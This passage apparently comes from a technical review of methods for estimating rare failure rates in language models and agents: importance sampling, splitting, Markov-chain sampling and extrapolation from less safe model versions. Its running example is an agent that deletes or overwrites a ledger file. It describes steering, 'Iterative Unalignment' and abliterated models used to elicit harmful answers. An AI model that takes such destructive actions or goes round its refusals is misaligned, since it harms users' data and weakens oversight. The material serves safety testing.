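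Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, prove an exact condition for the estimate to converge on the true rate as failures become rarer. The number of runs must be much larger than the weight of a typical failure of the original model, divided by $p$. In direct sampling every weight is 1, so $n$ must be much larger than $1/p$. In the ledger case, two thirds of the original model's failures are overwritings, with a weight of 20. Dividing 20 by 3 in 100,000 gives about 670,000, so a thousand runs are far too few and the tester needs several million. Beh and colleagues also prove that seeing many failures is necessary for convergence but not sufficient, and the 90 deletions are an example of many failures without convergence.

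A common safeguard is to draw some of the runs from the original model. If half the runs come from it, and the tester calculates each weight against the fifty-fifty mixture, no weight can exceed 2. This cuts the worst overestimate in the ledger case from 2% to about 0.2%, but the chance of seeing an overwriting in a thousand runs rises only to about 1%.

### Why weights degenerate in long runs

In the simplified ledger task, the proposal changed the probabilities of only two choices. Altering a real model tends to shift the probability of almost every token a little. The weight is a product over all tokens, so these small shifts compound.

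Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the number of samples needed is about $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For rare failures, $D$ is the average of $\ln(w/p)$ over the failures of the original model. The result is sharp when $\ln(w/p)$ is about the same for most failures, but otherwise the average can mislead. In the ledger case with overwriting, for example, $e^D$ is only about 12,000, far below the millions of runs that Beh and colleagues' condition requires.

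The divergence adds up along a run. Suppose the alteration turns every even choice between two words into a 57-to-43 choice, and these choices are unrelated to the failure. Each token then adds about 0.01 to $D$. This multiplies the number of runs needed by 1.6 over 50 tokens, by about 20,000 over 1,000 tokens, and by several hundred million over 2,000 tokens.

The weights must average 1 over all runs of the proposal, failing or not, but a typical 1,000-token run from this proposal has a weight of about 1/20,000. A tiny fraction of runs have enormous weights that bring the average up to 1, and a sample of ordinary size will probably contain none of them. The estimate is therefore usually far too low and occasionally far too high.

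How well behaved the weights are depends on how many tokens the alteration affects, not on the length of the run itself. An agent's run can contain many thousands of tokens, so an alteration that works for a short answer could be useless for an agent if it affects a large share of them. But if the proposal changes only two choices in a run of 100,000 tokens, the weights are as well behaved as those in the ledger task.

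### What effective sample size reveals

Testers usually check for degenerate weights by calculating the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

here taken over the failing runs. If all the weights are equal, it equals the number of failures. If one weight dwarfs the others, it is close to 1, which warns the tester that the estimate rests on a single run.

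The effective sample size for the 90 deletions is 90, the maximum. If the proposal then overwrites the file once, the effective sample size falls to about 1. A low value therefore reliably indicates a problem, but a high value shows only that the failures seen so far have similar weights. With unlimited runs, the effective sample size as a share of the failures would approach $1/(1+\chi^2)$, about one in 40,000 here, but in 999 tests out of 1,000 the tester would measure 100%. Yang and colleagues warn that unseen kinds of failure can make the divergence arbitrarily large while the observed effective sample size stays high.

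Other diagnostics have a similar problem. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) derives necessary and sufficient sample sizes from the chi-square divergence, but a tester would have to estimate that divergence from the same runs. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes an effective sample size based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but this is also computed only from the observed weights.

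The estimated standard error is worse. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, however different the two distributions are, it will very probably fall below any chosen tolerance by some sample size that depends only on the tolerance. In one of their simulations, the proposal was 100 tosses of a fair coin and the target was 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, which gave a false impression of accuracy.

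One suggested test is to compute the largest weight as a share of the total and trust the estimate only if this share is small, for example below 1%. This test can fail. Suppose the proposal picks evenly among a million outcomes, while the target puts half of its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the others. A thousand draws will almost certainly miss that one outcome. All the observed weights are then about 1/2, so the largest is only 0.1% of the total and the estimate passes the test.

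A tester could catch the problem in that example by checking whether the weights average 1, since they average 1/2. On the ledger task, the same check would have to detect a shortfall of 2 in 100,000, which is too small to distinguish from the noise. Missed failures are hard to detect this way because they are rare under the original model too.

### Steered models and the cross-entropy method

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on five small chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT. The failure was a harmful answer, as judged by another model. Such answers were often rare but possible. When Llama-3.1-8B always took the likeliest token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. (Some of these may be grading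 errors, since a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 answers would be enough to flag 63% of requests.)

The researchers made proposals with activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but also less stable weights. Two other settings keep the proposal close to the original model. One mixes the two models' probabilities at every token, so that no single ratio can become extreme. The other switches back to the original model after a given number of tokens, so every later ratio is exactly 1 and the weight stops changing.

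The researchers chose among these settings with the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for finding a proposal close to the ideal one. They first generated answers with randomly chosen settings. For each candidate setting $\phi$, they then calculated

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,F_i\,\ln q_\phi(\text{answer}_i)$$

and picked the setting with the lowest value. Only harmful answers count in this sum, and the weights correct for how the answers were generated. The winner is the setting most likely to produce the harmful answers that the original model would give. Trying another setting needs no new answers, only the probabilities of the existing ones. A tenth of the requests served for this search, and one setting per model then served for all requests.

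For comparison, the researchers generated 10,000 answers per request from each unaltered model and counted the harmful ones. Importance sampling was about as accurate with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For each of the five models, the steering strength chosen by the cross-entropy method gave a lower error than the others they tried. In a second experiment, they estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or made up facts, using 20 ordinary but leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

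The comparison becomes weak at low failure rates. At a rate of one in 10,000, the 10,000 answers contain only one harmful answer on average. Even at one in 1,000, ten harmful answers give a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. The comparison also excludes requests with a count of zero. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 would be dropped nine times out of ten, and otherwise its count would overestimate the rate by at least a factor of ten. The experiment therefore supports importance sampling for rates down to about one in 10,000, but provides little evidence about rarer failures.

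Some of the estimated rates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request. That estimate may be right, or it may be too low because the steered model gave harmful answers in a style Phi-4 would almost never use and missed the ones Phi-4 would occasionally give. No feasible number of direct samples could show which explanation is correct.

### Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues wanted to test importance sampling on much rarer events, where even finding examples to steer with is difficult. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the proposal by changing the model's weights (here its learned parameters, not importance weights). In each step, the current proposal generates a batch of outputs, and training adjusts it to increase

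$$\text{average over the batch of}\;\bigl[S-\lambda R\bigr].$$

The surrogate $S$ rewards progress towards the event even when the event occurs in no output. For example, if the event is that a certain word appears, $S$ is the average log-probability of that word over all positions. The penalty $R$ sums over tokens how far the proposal's probabilities have moved from the original model's. If $\lambda$ is too small, the proposal produces the event in only a few easy ways, and if it is too large, the event stays rare. The method therefore raises $\lambda$ when the effective sample size is below a target and lowers $\lambda$ when the effective sample size is above it. After training, the method freezes the proposal and samples fresh outputs from it for the estimate.

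The researchers needed events whose true probability they could check. Most were events such as "this word appears within the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens". For these, they could generate ordinary outputs and add up the probability the model assigned to the word at each position before it first appeared. Every output contributes to this sum, even if the word never appears, so about a million outputs were enough to estimate rates of a few in a billion to within about 1%. This method works because a single known token completes the event, which is rarely true of an agent's failures.

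They tested 319 events, with probabilities down to about one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. The table shows some results for GPT-2 Small. "Needed" is the number of outputs required for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. The last column also accounts for training the proposal.

| Event | Probability | Needed by counting | Needed after training | Saving in computing time |
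|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One word, 50 tokens | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three words in order, 10 tokens | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three words in any order, 10 tokens | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three words in order, 10 tokens | 1 in 10,000 | 29,000 | 256 | 0.4 times |
| Three words in any order, 10 tokens | 1 in 2,000 | 5,900 | 384 | 0.09 times |

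The first row is an average over ten events. For single words this rare, the average saving was more than 800-fold at all three output lengths and every plotted accuracy level. On one processor, the estimate for 50-token outputs took about 37 minutes instead of 25 days.

The savings are much smaller for events that need several words, and for the more common events in the last two rows, training uses more compute than it saves. Events that allow the words in any order are harder than ordered ones because the proposal has to cover every order. The ledger problem has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the proposal is more likely to miss some failures when there are more ways to fail.

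The accuracy standard is also loose. An estimate within a factor of ten is enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in a thousand, but not to determine which of two similar agents is safer. The strictest standard plotted is about a factor of three, and importance sampling's advantage in the number of outputs needed shrinks as the standard gets stricter. There is also a theoretical reason to keep counting where it is feasible. Beh and colleagues study a standard test case with normal distributions, in which the best normal proposal needs far fewer samples than counting for a roughly accurate estimate. But its weights have such extreme tails that they conjecture counting may converge faster once both methods have enough samples.

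The cross-entropy method did badly on these rarer events. When Yang and colleagues used its classical, weighted form to train a proposal for a word with a probability of 6 in 10,000, the word became only 1.6 times as common. The method learns from outputs that already come close to the event, and there are too few of these when the event is very rare. A simpler, unweighted version greatly improved efficiency on some 10-token outputs but did not improve it on 50-token ones.

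### From short outputs to agents

Importance sampling requires the original model's probability for every token in a run, and a way to alter the model. A company testing its own agent has both, but an outside tester usually has neither and has to estimate the failure rate by counting failures in ordinary runs. Reichherzer and colleagues have this access and use reweighting to cross-check estimates from a different method.

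The evidence so far also comes from short outputs produced without tools. Angell and colleagues studied single answers from models that don't reason before answering, and Yang and colleagues studied outputs of at most 50 tokens. Yang and colleagues' savings held up between 10 and 50 tokens, which is encouraging, but an agent's run may be hundreds of times longer.

Switching back to the original model looks like the most promising way to handle long runs, since only the altered stretch adds to the spread of the weights. In the ledger task, a tester might alter the model only at the step where it chooses what to delete. But the tester has to know where failures begin. Altering only the deletion step would not help the tester find runs in which the agent overwrites the file an hour later while fixing the tests.

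A surrogate has the same limitation. Yang and colleagues suggest that when the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then issuing a destructive delete command, rewarding delete commands in general may be enough. False alarms do little harm, because the grader discards them. Leaving out a real way to fail is much worse, and this surrogate leaves out overwriting.

This makes the estimate more useful as a lower bound than as an upper bound. The total failure rate can't be lower than the rate of the failures the tester has found, so the 90 deletions are good evidence that the agent loses ledger.db at least 0.8 times in 100,000 runs. Even if the weights vary widely, an unbiased estimate that can't be negative will exceed 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time, so dividing it by 20 always gives a valid but crude 95% lower bound.

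To get an upper bound that includes failures nobody thought of, the tester still needs runs of the unaltered agent. If 30,000 of them produce no failures, the 95% upper bound is 10 in 100,000. Combined with the lower bound from the deletions, that puts the rate between about 0.8 and 10 in 100,000, a range that includes the true value of 3. Lowering the upper bound requires more direct runs, or some other reason to believe that the proposal covers all the important ways to fail.

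## Copying promising partial runs: splitting methods

Importance sampling goes wrong when the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Splitting avoids this by leaving the model unchanged. The tester pauses a batch of runs partway, drops some of the harmless-looking ones, copies those that seem likely to fail, and lets the original model continue the remaining runs and the copies. The tester doesn't need the model's token probabilities or have to multiply ratios over a long run.

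### Multiplying the stages

Splitting breaks a rare failure into stages and estimates the chance of completing each stage from the end of the previous one:

$$p=P(\text{stage 1})\times P(\text{stage 2}\mid\text{stage 1})\times\cdots$$

Four stages with a chance of one in 10 each give a failure rate of one in 10,000. With 1,000 partial runs per stage, each stage's estimate has a relative error of 9.5%, and the product has one of 19%. Direct sampling needs about 278,000 complete runs for the same precision. If the stages are equally long, the 4,000 partial runs cost as much as 1,000 complete ones. (This assumes that all runs reaching the end of a stage have about the same chance of completing the next.)

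In the simplified ledger task, the two stages are the decision to clear the whole folder (one in 1,000 runs) and the failure to exclude ledger.db (one in 100 of those). A tester could start 100,000 runs and stop each one after the first decision. About 100 will decide to clear the folder. Copying each of these runs 100 times gives 10,000 continuations, of which about 100 delete ledger.db. The estimate is 100/100,000 × 100/10,000, or one in 100,000, with a relative error of about 14%. Direct sampling would take five million complete runs for the same error. Importance sampling did better with a thousand runs, but it required a suitable altered model.

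Copies of the same run share a history, so 100 failures that descend from a handful of runs provide less information about the failure rate than 100 independent failures. The safest way to measure the error is to repeat the whole procedure several times and compare the estimates.

Runs don't always advance in step, so a more general version gives each partial run, or *walker*, a weight. Suppose eight walkers start the ledger task with a weight of 1/8 each. At the first pause, seven are about to delete only the temporary files and one is about to clear the folder. The tester wants four walkers in each group:

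- The harmless group has a total weight of 7/8. The tester draws four walkers from the seven at random and gives each a weight of 7/32.
- The other group has a total weight of 1/8. The tester makes four copies of its only walker and gives each a weight of 1/32.

The total weight is still 28/32 + 4/32 = 1. If one of the four copies then deletes ledger.db and no other walker does, the estimated failure rate is 1/32. Without copying, the risky walker would have continued only once, and the estimate would have been either 0 or 1/8.

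### The weighted ensemble algorithm

Huber and Kim introduced this weighting in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind, under the name weighted ensemble. Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models. Their algorithm starts $N$ walkers with a weight of $1/N$ each and repeats three steps:

1. **Propagate.** The original model extends every walker to the next checkpoint. The weights stay the same.
2. **Bin.** A progress signal sorts the walkers into groups, called bins, with similar prospects of failure.
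3. **Resample.** Each occupied bin gets about the same number of new walkers, however little weight it has. If a bin has total weight $W$ and gets $n$ new walkers, each is a copy of old walker $i$ with probability $w_i/W$ and has weight $W/n$.

After the last stretch, the estimate is the total weight of the walkers that ended in the failure.

The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. The copies of walker $i$ have an expected total weight of

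$$n\times\frac{w_i}{W}\times\frac{W}{n}=w_i,$$

so resampling doesn't change the expected weight of any partial run. Since the original model writes every continuation, the expected weight of the failing runs equals the failure rate, even if the bins are random.

What a poor progress signal costs is precision. With many walkers, the variance of the estimate is about $\sigma^2/N$, where

$$\sigma^2=U_0+\sum_{k}\sum_{b}\frac{\pi_{k,b}^2}{\alpha_{k,b}}\,\bigl(U_{k,b}+V_{k,b}\bigr).$$

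Here $\pi_{k,b}$ is the probability that an ordinary run is in bin $b$ at checkpoint $k$, and $\alpha_{k,b}$ is the share of walkers assigned to that bin. $V_{k,b}$ is the variance, among runs in that bin, of the chance of eventual failure. $U_{k,b}$ measures how much that chance will vary by the next checkpoint, and $U_0$ measures the same thing between the start and the first checkpoint.

If one run in 1,000 belongs in a risky bin and the bin gets half the walkers, the factor $\pi^2/\alpha$ is two in a million. If the bin got one in 1,000 walkers, the factor would be 500 times as large. Giving the risky bin half the walkers also raises the harmless bin's factor from about 1 to 2, so the method lowers the variance if the failures come from the risky bin and raises it otherwise. The method beats direct sampling only if $\sigma^2$ is below $p(1-p)$.

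Splitting can perform poorly when walkers are binned at random. If the risky walker shares a bin with three harmless ones of equal weight, four random draws from the bin miss it 32% of the time. After several checkpoints, it has probably been lost.

### How much the weighted ensemble saved

Liu and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. A failure was a continuation that a classifier labeled toxic. For one prompt, about a girl who tries to open an old cabinet, direct sampling of about a million continuations gave an estimated rate of 1.24 in 100,000. The table shows how much estimates from 14,336 samples varied. The first row is calculated from the binomial distribution. A gain of 2 means that direct sampling needs twice as many samples for the same precision.

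| Progress signal | Standard deviation of the estimates, per 100,000 | Estimates of exactly zero | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (direct sampling) | 2.9 | 84% | 1 |
| Random bins | 7.0 | 91% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score of the text so far | 4.8 | 6% | 0.38 |
| Model's internal activity, then toxicity score | 2.0 | 3% | 2.16 |

The toxicity score alone did worse than direct sampling, probably because it is hard to predict a story's ending from its first few words. Grouping walkers by the model's internal activity worked better early on, and the researchers switched to the toxicity score at the eighth checkpoint. The choice of internal signal also mattered, since a similar signal had a gain of only 1.01.

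The twofold gain is modest. The standard deviation is still larger than the rate, and reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 3.7 million samples instead of 8.1 million. The clearest benefit is that a single estimate is rarely zero. The reference rate is itself uncertain by more than a quarter, because the million direct samples contained only 13 toxic stories.

The researchers also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers, using 1,024 samples per estimate. For requests about illegal goods, where the harmful-answer rate was 0.25%, the estimates varied by 0.07 percentage points, compared with about 0.16 for direct sampling. For disinformation, where the rate was 2.6%, they varied by 0.52 points, and direct sampling would have done equally well. Both comparisons are based on only five repeats.

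Splitting has a clearer advantage when the tester changes the definition of failure after sampling. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. The weighted ensemble with a similar signal reused the old samples and estimated 28.5 per 100,000. The steering method of Angell and colleagues estimated only 12.1, because its altered model had concentrated on the original failure.

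The same property helps with failures that nobody foresaw. Suppose a tester of the ledger task looks only for folder clearing and assigns half of 10,000 walkers to the harmless-looking bin. The agent overwrites ledger.db in 2 of every 100,000 runs, so the test has about a 10% chance of catching an overwrite, compared with 18% for direct sampling and 1% for the altered model that rarely overwrites. If one appears, it adds only about 2 in 10,000 to the estimate. With ten equally filled bins instead of two, the chance of catching one would fall to about 2%.

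### Choosing the stages during the test

A tester often doesn't know in advance where to put the stages. Adaptive multilevel splitting sets them from the data. It ranks samples by a score, discards those below a threshold chosen from the scores, and replaces them with copies of the survivors. The fraction that survives estimates the probability of passing that stage. This repeats with higher thresholds until the samples reach the failure, and the product of the fractions estimates the failure probability.

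*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to models with one, two and four layers. It estimates how often a particular token is the model's top choice when the input is random, for probabilities from one in a billion to one in 100,000. The samples are points in the space of the model's internal activity, so copies would stay identical if the method didn't move them at random after each stage. Copies of an agent's run don't need this step because they diverge as the model continues them.

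The method was more accurate than the best earlier one, by an error measure that treats over- and underestimates alike. But it sampled from a fitted approximation of the model's internal activity, so its estimates are unbiased only to the extent that the approximation is accurate. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to errors in the approximation. The earlier method tended to overestimate, and it scored better than the new one when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates more heavily, as a safety tester might. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also uses adaptive stages for variation in inputs, but without access to the model's internals.

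### Rewriting whole outputs

Markov-chain sampling starts with a complete output and keeps revising it. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, cut the output at a random point and had the original model write a new ending. In its simplest form, the method then accepts the new version with probability

$$\min\bigl(1,\;e^{\lambda(s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}})}\bigr),$$

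where $s$ is a score for closeness to the rare event. It always accepts a higher score and sometimes accepts a lower one. In the long run, each output appears in proportion to its original probability times $e^{\lambda s}$. The researchers used several values of the tilt $\lambda$ and combined the results to recover the original probabilities. The model's own probabilities cancel, so the method needs only outputs.

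In an experiment on how often TinyStories-8M writes text that is very hard to read, Markov-chain sampling reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling did, with about 400 million tokens for each method. One extreme output repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times. In the far tail, doubling the number of steps changed some estimates by nearly 100%, so these estimates give little more than the order of magnitude.

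Yang and colleagues tested this method on events with known probabilities, in which GPT-2 Small writes a particular token within ten tokens. Each estimate used 128,000 outputs. The method estimated 6.0 in 10,000 for an event with a true probability of 6.2 in 10,000, and 0.7 in 100,000 for one with a true probability of 1.1 in 100,000. For three rarer events, with probabilities from 1.8 in a million down to 1.4 in 100 million, it never produced the event, so its estimate was zero. Yang and colleagues warn that the chains can miss an event and still pass the standard convergence check.

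This is weak evidence against Markov-chain sampling in general, because the tilt in this test was mild. It made the first event only 1.7 times as common and the second about six times as common. Yang and colleagues used the same range of tilts for every event without tuning, and a stronger tilt might have reached the rarer events.

### Branching an agent's run

A tester can copy a partial story by copying its text, but copying a partial agent run also requires copying the environment the agent has changed. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, point out that deleting a command from the agent's history doesn't bring back the files that command removed. Testers have to save the files and the memory of running programs together, because if they restore only the files, a running program may still rely on contents that no longer exist on disk.

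Splitting requires an environment that the tester can save and restore partway through a run, not just reset to the start. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) explains that, for simulators in general, each copy must also continue with fresh randomness. For an agent, that means a new seed for the model's sampling, as in repeated runs from the start. Splitting won't work if the agent has acted on something the tester can't restore, such as a live website.

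Dong and colleagues built a system that saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds and happens while the model writes its next action. Restoring takes about 2 milliseconds. Two existing systems needed 0.8 to 1.1 seconds to save and 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to restore. Even these would be fast enough for splitting, since ten checkpoints would add about 15 seconds to a coding run that uses five minutes of GPU time. Faster systems matter more for training and for tree search, in which an agent constantly backtracks to try other actions.

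No published study appears to have used splitting to estimate a rare failure rate for a tool-using agent. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) restarts such agents from saved states to train them to choose better actions. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) searches through an agent's possible runs and adds up the probability of the safe ones, but doesn't copy and reweight sampled runs.

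The closest precedent is the milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues introduced in 2024 to test whether agents could complete dangerous tasks. They divided each task into milestones, prepared a starting state for each, and ran the agent ten times from every state. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a four-milestone task on which all 40 runs failed. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would give a 97.5% upper bound of 8.8% on the chance of completing it. Under the paper's assumptions, the 40 runs from prepared states lower that bound to 0.088<sup>4</sup>, or about 6 in 100,000.

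The much lower bound is valid only if the agent is at least as likely to succeed from the prepared states as from those it reaches itself, whatever happened earlier in the run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how this condition can fail. Suppose some hidden factor is present in one attempt in 100 and makes the agent pass every milestone. Testing two milestones separately would give a success rate of one in 100 for each, and multiplying these rates would give one in 10,000, but the agent would complete both once in 100 attempts. Splitting avoids this error because it copies states that the agent reached itself, along with their history. But the agent has to reach the first stage unaided, which took 100,000 partial runs in the ledger task.

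### Failures without warning signs

The main weakness of splitting is that it needs visible progress towards the failure. Suppose the agent works normally until its delete command, where it writes the wrong folder name once in 100,000 runs. All the runs look equally safe before that command, so the tester has no reason to copy one rather than another. Copying would avoid repeating the early steps, but the failure would remain just as rare among the continuations.

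Yang and colleagues give deleting important data as an example of a failure whose yes-or-no definition provides no intermediate score. The ideal score would be the chance of failure from the current point, but calculating it is as hard as building the ideal proposal model for importance sampling. Training a model to predict it would require examples of failures, and only one in every 100,000 ordinary runs of the ledger task fails.

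Splitting a run at smaller steps sometimes helps. The tester can pause the model in the middle of a command, for example after it has written the delete instruction but before it has named the folder. The environment doesn't change while the model writes, so the tester can copy the partial text without saving the environment again. If several unusual tokens lead up to the wrong name, each can serve as a stage. If the failure depends on a single unlikely token, there is no earlier stage to split, but a tester who knows which token to look for and has access to the model's probabilities can read that token's probability directly instead of sampling until it appears.

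## Extrapolating from frequent failures to rare ones

To extrapolate, the tester measures the failure rate under conditions that make failure common, finds out how the rate changes as conditions approach normal, and extends that trend to estimate a rate too small to count. This can take very few runs, and it needs neither a proposal that covers every way to fail nor warning signs partway through a run. Importance sampling and splitting correct for the way they produce extra failures, so with enough runs they converge on the true rate. Extrapolation doesn't guarantee this, because it relies on the trend continuing beyond the measured range.

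### Mixing a safe model with an unsafe one

Developers often have a less safe version of their model, for example from an earlier stage of training. Pernice and Aranguri used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and an "abliterated" copy that lacks the internal direction behind refusals. They mixed the two at every token. At mixing level $\alpha$, the probability of a token after history $h$ is

$$\pi_\alpha(\text{token}\mid h)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{unsafe}}(\text{token}\mid h)^{1-\alpha}\;\pi(\text{token}\mid h)^{\alpha}.$$

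Level 0 is the unsafe copy and level 1 is the original model. As $\alpha$ rose, the logarithm of the rate at which the model complied with a harmful request fell in a roughly straight line, provided the rate was below 50%. (Above that, the line has to flatten, because no rate can exceed 100%.)

Suppose an unsafe copy exists for the ledger task, and the mixed agent deletes ledger.db in 10% of runs at level 0.6 and in 1% at level 0.7. If every further 0.1 divides the rate by ten, the original agent fails once in 100,000 runs. With 1,000 runs at each of the two levels, one standard error of this estimate is a factor of about 3.6. That is imprecise, but running the original agent 2,000 times instead would show no failures 98% of the time.

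Pernice and Aranguri's procedure starts at level 0.95 and moves towards the unsafe copy in steps of 0.05, drawing ten outputs at each level, until at least half comply. It then moves back towards the original, drawing up to 100 outputs per level, and stops at the first level where none comply. The estimate comes from a line fitted to the logarithms of the nonzero rates. The stopping rule probably pushes estimates up. If a level's true rate is 1%, 37% of batches of 100 outputs will show no compliance, and the level is then left out of the fit. In the remaining batches, the measured rate averages 1.6%.

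The test used harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that the original model refused 100 times out of 100, split by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 outputs. The method separated the two groups as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many outputs. The test measured only ranking, so the score would have been the same if every estimate had been ten times too high. The method also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the abliterated copy as the proposal, without the tuning that made importance sampling efficient in earlier work.

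The estimate assumes that the line stays straight up to level 1. Runs at one more level would reveal a gradual bend. In the ledger example, 10,000 runs at level 0.8 should produce about ten failures if the line is straight. Failures from overwriting ledger.db are harder to detect this way. If they occur in 2 of every 100,000 runs at every mixing level, the line still gives a rate of 1 in 100,000 at level 1, while the true rate is 3 in 100,000. Even at level 0.9, the overwriting only raises the rate from 10 to 12 in 100,000, and detecting that difference would take more than a million runs.

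### ALE: a trend from a single batch

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate the trend from one level instead of several. ALE (amplify, locate, estimate) needs two versions of a model, from before and after the fine-tuning that made a failure rare, and the full token probabilities of both.

**Amplify.** Let $M$ be the model before fine-tuning and $N$ the model after it. ALE numbers the path so that $N$ is at $-1$, $M$ is at 0, and positive levels continue beyond $M$, which reverses the fine-tuning more than completely:

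$$\ln p_\alpha=\ln p_M+\alpha\,d-\ln Z_\alpha,\qquad d=\ln p_M-\ln p_N.$$

$Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities at each token add up to 1. In the paper's main example, fine-tuning taught Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens using a function whose running time reveals nothing about them. The model fails when it instead uses an ordinary equality test, whose timing can leak information.

**Locate.** The best place to measure is where failures are common but the log rate still rises in a straight line. ALE finds it without grading anything. It draws about 128 outputs per level and computes their Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$ from $M$. If outputs differed only in whether they failed, $D$ would depend only on the failure rate $P$ at that level and the rate $q$ at level 0:

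$$D=P\ln\frac{P}{q}+(1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-q}.$$

As $P$ approaches 1, $D$ levels off at $-\ln q$, so the height of the plateau gives a value for $q$, and each lower value of $D$ then gives a value for $P$. Real outputs differ in many other ways, which makes these values unreliable as failure rates. ALE uses only the shape of the curve. It finds stretches where the log rate rises at a steady slope and uses the top end of the last one as its anchor, $\alpha^*$.

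**Estimate.** ALE then draws and grades 1,024 new outputs at the anchor. The share that fail gives the rate there, and the failures also reveal the slope. Define the score of an output as the speed at which its log-probability changes with $\alpha$. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\ln P(\alpha)=\frac{1}{P(\alpha)}\sum_{\text{failing outputs}}p_\alpha\,\frac{d\ln p_\alpha}{d\alpha}=\text{mean score of the failures}.$$

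The score is easy to compute. For each token, it adds the value of $d$ for the token the model wrote and subtracts the average of $d$ over all the tokens it could have written. With $\hat s$ for the mean score of the sampled failures, the estimate at any lower level $\beta$ is

$$\hat P(\beta)=\hat P(\alpha^*)\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)\hat s}.$$

In the main example, the anchor was at 4.5 and 124 of the 1,024 outputs failed. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units from the anchor. If the mean score were 1.7, the model's estimated failure rate would be $0.121\times e^{-9.35}$, or about one in 100,000. An error of 0.1 in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of 1.7.

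The identity is exact only at the anchor. If the slope changes by at most $C$ per unit, extrapolating over a distance $\Delta$ can add an error of up to $C\Delta^2/2$ to the log rate. With $C=0.1$ and $\Delta=5.5$, the estimated rate could be off by a factor of up to 4.5. The scores can also be used to estimate the curvature at the anchor, but not further down.

### How accurate ALE was

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts on 41 targets, each the failure rate of one model on one coding prompt. The model completed a single expression in 29 targets and wrote a whole function in the other 12. The estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 targets, with rates down to a few in 100,000. The typical error was a factor of about 1.4. With the same amount of grading, a line through four levels had a typical error of 2.1 on the targets where both methods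 worked, compared with 1.35 for the single batch.

On the short expressions, the ungraded scan brought the total to about 3,600 outputs per prompt, of which 1,000 or so were graded. The ungraded outputs add little to the total expense when people or expensive models do the grading. But in the ledger task, the grader only compares two files, so the runs themselves are the main expense.

The same batch also gives an importance-sampling estimate, which ALE reports as a cross-check. The table shows six of the function targets. The untuned model failed too often on these tasks, so $M$ and $N$ both came from the same fine-tuning, $M$ from an earlier stage and $N$ from a later one. "Step 8" means after eight training steps. A value of 1 means the estimate equals the direct count. "Tuned reweighting" uses a proposal that the researchers chose with a graded pilot and the cross-entropy method. "Coverage"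 is the share of the target model's failing programs that also appeared among the amplified failures.

| Failure and model | Direct rate | ALE | Reweighting, same batch | Tuned reweighting | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Encryption, step 10 | 12 in 100,000 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0% |
| File loading, step 8 | 10 in 100,000 | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 | 0% |
| File loading, step 9 | 8 in 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 | 12% |
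| Login tokens, step 6 | 110 in 100,000 | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 | 61% |
| Encryption, step 7 | 390 in 100,000 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 90% |
| Text patterns, step 10 | 19 in 100,000 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 | 97% |

Reweighting was more accurate when amplification reproduced nearly all the target's failures, and ALE was more accurate when it didn't. On the short expressions, which fail in only one form, tuned reweighting had the lowest typical error, 1.19, but needed about four times as many graded outputs. A tester can't use coverage to choose between the methods, because calculating it requires the direct count. In the first row, the tester would see two estimates that differ by a factor of 100 and know only that at least one was wrong.

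Some of ALE's success at low coverage may be luck. All the direct failures at steps 8 and 9 of the file-loading task used the safe loading function but didn't catch one type of error. Amplification mostly produced other failing programs, so the slope came from those. The estimate was nearly right at step 8 and eight times too low at step 9.

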